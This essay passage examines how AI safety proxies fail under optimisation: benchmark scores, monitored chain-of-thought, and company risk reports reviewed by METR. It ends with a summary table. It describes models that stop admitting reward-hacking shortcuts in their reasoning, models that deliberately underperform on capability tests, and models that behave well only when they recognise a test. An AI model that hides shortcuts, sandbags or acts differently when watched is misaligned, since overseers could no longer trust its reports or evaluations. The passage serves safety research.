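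This is causal failure again, but here training changed the measure directly. Suppose the model gets 1 point for passing a task's tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. On a task that it can't solve properly, it gets 0 for an honest failure, 0.5 for an admitted shortcut and 1 for a silent one. Training that raises the score will favour silence, even without any intent to deceive. In a comparable Google run, the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although the comparison involves only two runs.

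This optimization took place inside a trained system, and the researchers hadn't intended to penalize the reasoning. The run therefore doesn't show that a research community has optimized this proxy, which would require researchers to choose their methods by it. For example, a laboratory might compare two training methods, one with the figures in the "Start" column and the other with those in the "End" column. If it chose the method with fewer admitted shortcuts, it would adopt the worse one.

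Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule removes the pressure from training, but the laboratory in the example could follow it fully and still make the wrong choice. If many laboratories made such choices across many models, the choices would favour methods that produce quiet models, much as hiring by publication count favours careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulations. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. To prevent it, researchers would need to detect shortcuts from the solutions themselves, as Google did, and compare methods by the total number of shortcuts.

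Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as taking shortcuts, more common. The framework may help researchers separate these two kinds of pressure. They could use it to find out how much of a change came from training, then look to their own choices between methods to explain the rest.

The proxy can also weaken without any penalty if models get better at controlling what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, better than all the models available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no benchmark for the ability existed yet.

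### A finding of low risk

AI companies also publish overall judgments about whether their models could cause a catastrophe. When a company judges the risk to be low, readers may take this as a sign that its alignment work has succeeded.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

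The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

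Their reasoning breaks the link between the finding and the aim. In simplified form,

risk = chance that a model attempts something catastrophic × chance that it succeeds.

If the chance of an attempt is 10 percent and its chance of success is 0.1 percent, the risk is 0.01 percent. If better alignment training halves the chance of an attempt in a later model, but the chance of success rises to 5 percent, the risk is 0.25 percent, 25 times what it was. The low figure for the earlier model was correct, but it was almost no evidence about alignment.

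This would be extremal failure if people kept trusting the same methods for much stronger models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this danger among its limitations, saying that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also lists the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. This second possibility matters most for the METR reviewers' conclusion, because if limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, a model that deliberately underperforms in capability tests would undermine that reason.

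Anthropic supports its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely with several lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its assessment of current ones. The combined strength of this evidence depends on whether all of it could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of three checks would miss a severely misaligned model 30 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 percent of the time. If they all fail whenever a model recognizes that it is being tested, they could all miss it as much as 30 percent of the time.

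Tests of automated research, in which AI systems do the work of scientists and engineers, may already have reached their limit. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the February 2026 report did not adequately support a verdict of "very low" risk. By August, according to the commentary on the new report, Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were saturated. A saturated test can't show how far past a threshold a model has gone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

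Adversarial failure is harder to assess. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a finding of low risk, chooses the thresholds, and revised two of them between its risk reports. It also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. If a company vetoed every unfavourable review, a favourable one would carry no information. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted this review, which contained strong criticism, and it raised its own risk rating. These actions do not look like those of a company that will do anything for a good result.

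Outside scrutiny is still limited. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing what led to them, much as they would if the reason were dishonest.

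A finding can also be wrong without any bias. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic had changed one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological weapons to a worse one after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

One way to test the assessors would be to give them models that someone else has secretly trained to be misaligned. The test would need quite a few models, because a method that misses a quarter of them would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching ten out of ten.

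### The case for measurable tasks

Some researchers conclude from these failures that they need measurable tasks, even imperfect ones, to keep alignment work honest. The same failures might seem to favour giving up on scores and relying on careful thought about the problem.

Ren and colleagues exposed many bad benchmarks, but they are also wary of relying on verbal argument alone to choose research areas. For most of the areas they examine, they list verbal arguments for and against working on the area, and label them all dubious. One of these arguments cites Goodhart's law as a reason not to give advanced AI systems ethical goals. Their point is that the arguments on each side sound about equally convincing. ETHICS and the sycophancy test both belong to "machine ethics", but Ren and colleagues found by measuring that ETHICS scores rise with capability while sycophancy test scores fall, which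 would be hard to guess from a description of the tests.

Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Apollo Research hopes that numbers will provide common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate discussions of how training changes models. An explicit goal also lets people see when someone has missed it. Cheng points out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of some of the company's highest priorities, had no goal for alignment, so nobody can hold the company to one.

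Work without measurable tasks can drift too. Funders and employers still have to choose among researchers, and without scores they will tend to choose by reputation, or by how persuasive an argument sounds to people who already share its assumptions. These are also proxies, and researchers can learn to satisfy them. Ren and colleagues say something like this happened to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't fully judge themselves. They say the term increasingly came to describe methods for improving performance in mathematics. But the example also supports the view that measurable tasks can lead research astray, because researchers in the area had such tasks, and two of the most common ones turned out to be tests of capability.

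Whether scores beat informal judgment depends on how well each still tracks true value once researchers optimize for it. If a funder picks the best of 100 projects by a proxy whose correlation with true value is ρ, the winner's true value is on average 2.5ρ standard deviations above the mean. A benchmark with a correlation of 0.5 would give 1.25 standard deviations, and expert judgment with a correlation of 0.3 would give 0.75. If researchers then optimize for the benchmark until its correlation drops to 0.2, it gives only 0.5, and the experts do better, provided that nobody has learned to impress them as well. Nobody has measured these correlations for alignment research, so advocates of scores and advocates of informal judgment are both partly guessing.

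The defenders' remedy could also become a target. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and they call anything below 40 percent low. A designer whose benchmark has a correlation of 80 percent could halve that correlation by adding random noise with three times the variance of the original scores, for example by using very few questions. The benchmark would then look more distinct from capability without measuring anything better. Ren and colleagues do warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

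The case for keeping measurement still seems convincing, because researchers found every failure in this section by measuring something else. Google found the hidden shortcuts by examining the solutions, and Ren and colleagues found the capability problem by comparing benchmarks. This supports keeping many measurable tasks and checking them against one another. It gives much less support for awarding grants or jobs, or permitting a model's release, based on any single score.

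| Proxy | Likely failure | Observation that would confirm it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark scores | Causal: general capability raises the score | Making a model more capable, with no extra safety training, raises its score but not its safety on an independent check | Fairly good for several benchmarks in 2024, but from comparisons between models, not experiments |
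| The best result among many safety methods | Regressional: the winner was partly lucky | The winning method loses much of its lead in new runs | Indirect: few benchmark papers test for chance |
| Good behaviour in tests | Causal or adversarial: the model recognizes the test | Misbehaviour increases when the model can't tell the test from real use | Disputed between Anthropic and AISI |
| Few admitted shortcuts | Causal: training changes what the model writes | Mentions fall under a penalty while shortcuts don't, and mentions stay constant without it | Good for one small training run; none yet for researchers' choices between methods |
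| A company's finding of low risk | Extremal: the methods have been tried only on models of limited capability | Assessors still find low risk when given stronger models that someone has secretly made dangerous | Weak so far: METR doubts the methods, but agreed with the finding |
| A company's finding of low risk | Adversarial: the company gains from a favourable verdict | Findings are more favourable when the company controls what reviewers see or publish | Weak: the motive is clear, but Anthropic published criticism and raised its own rating |
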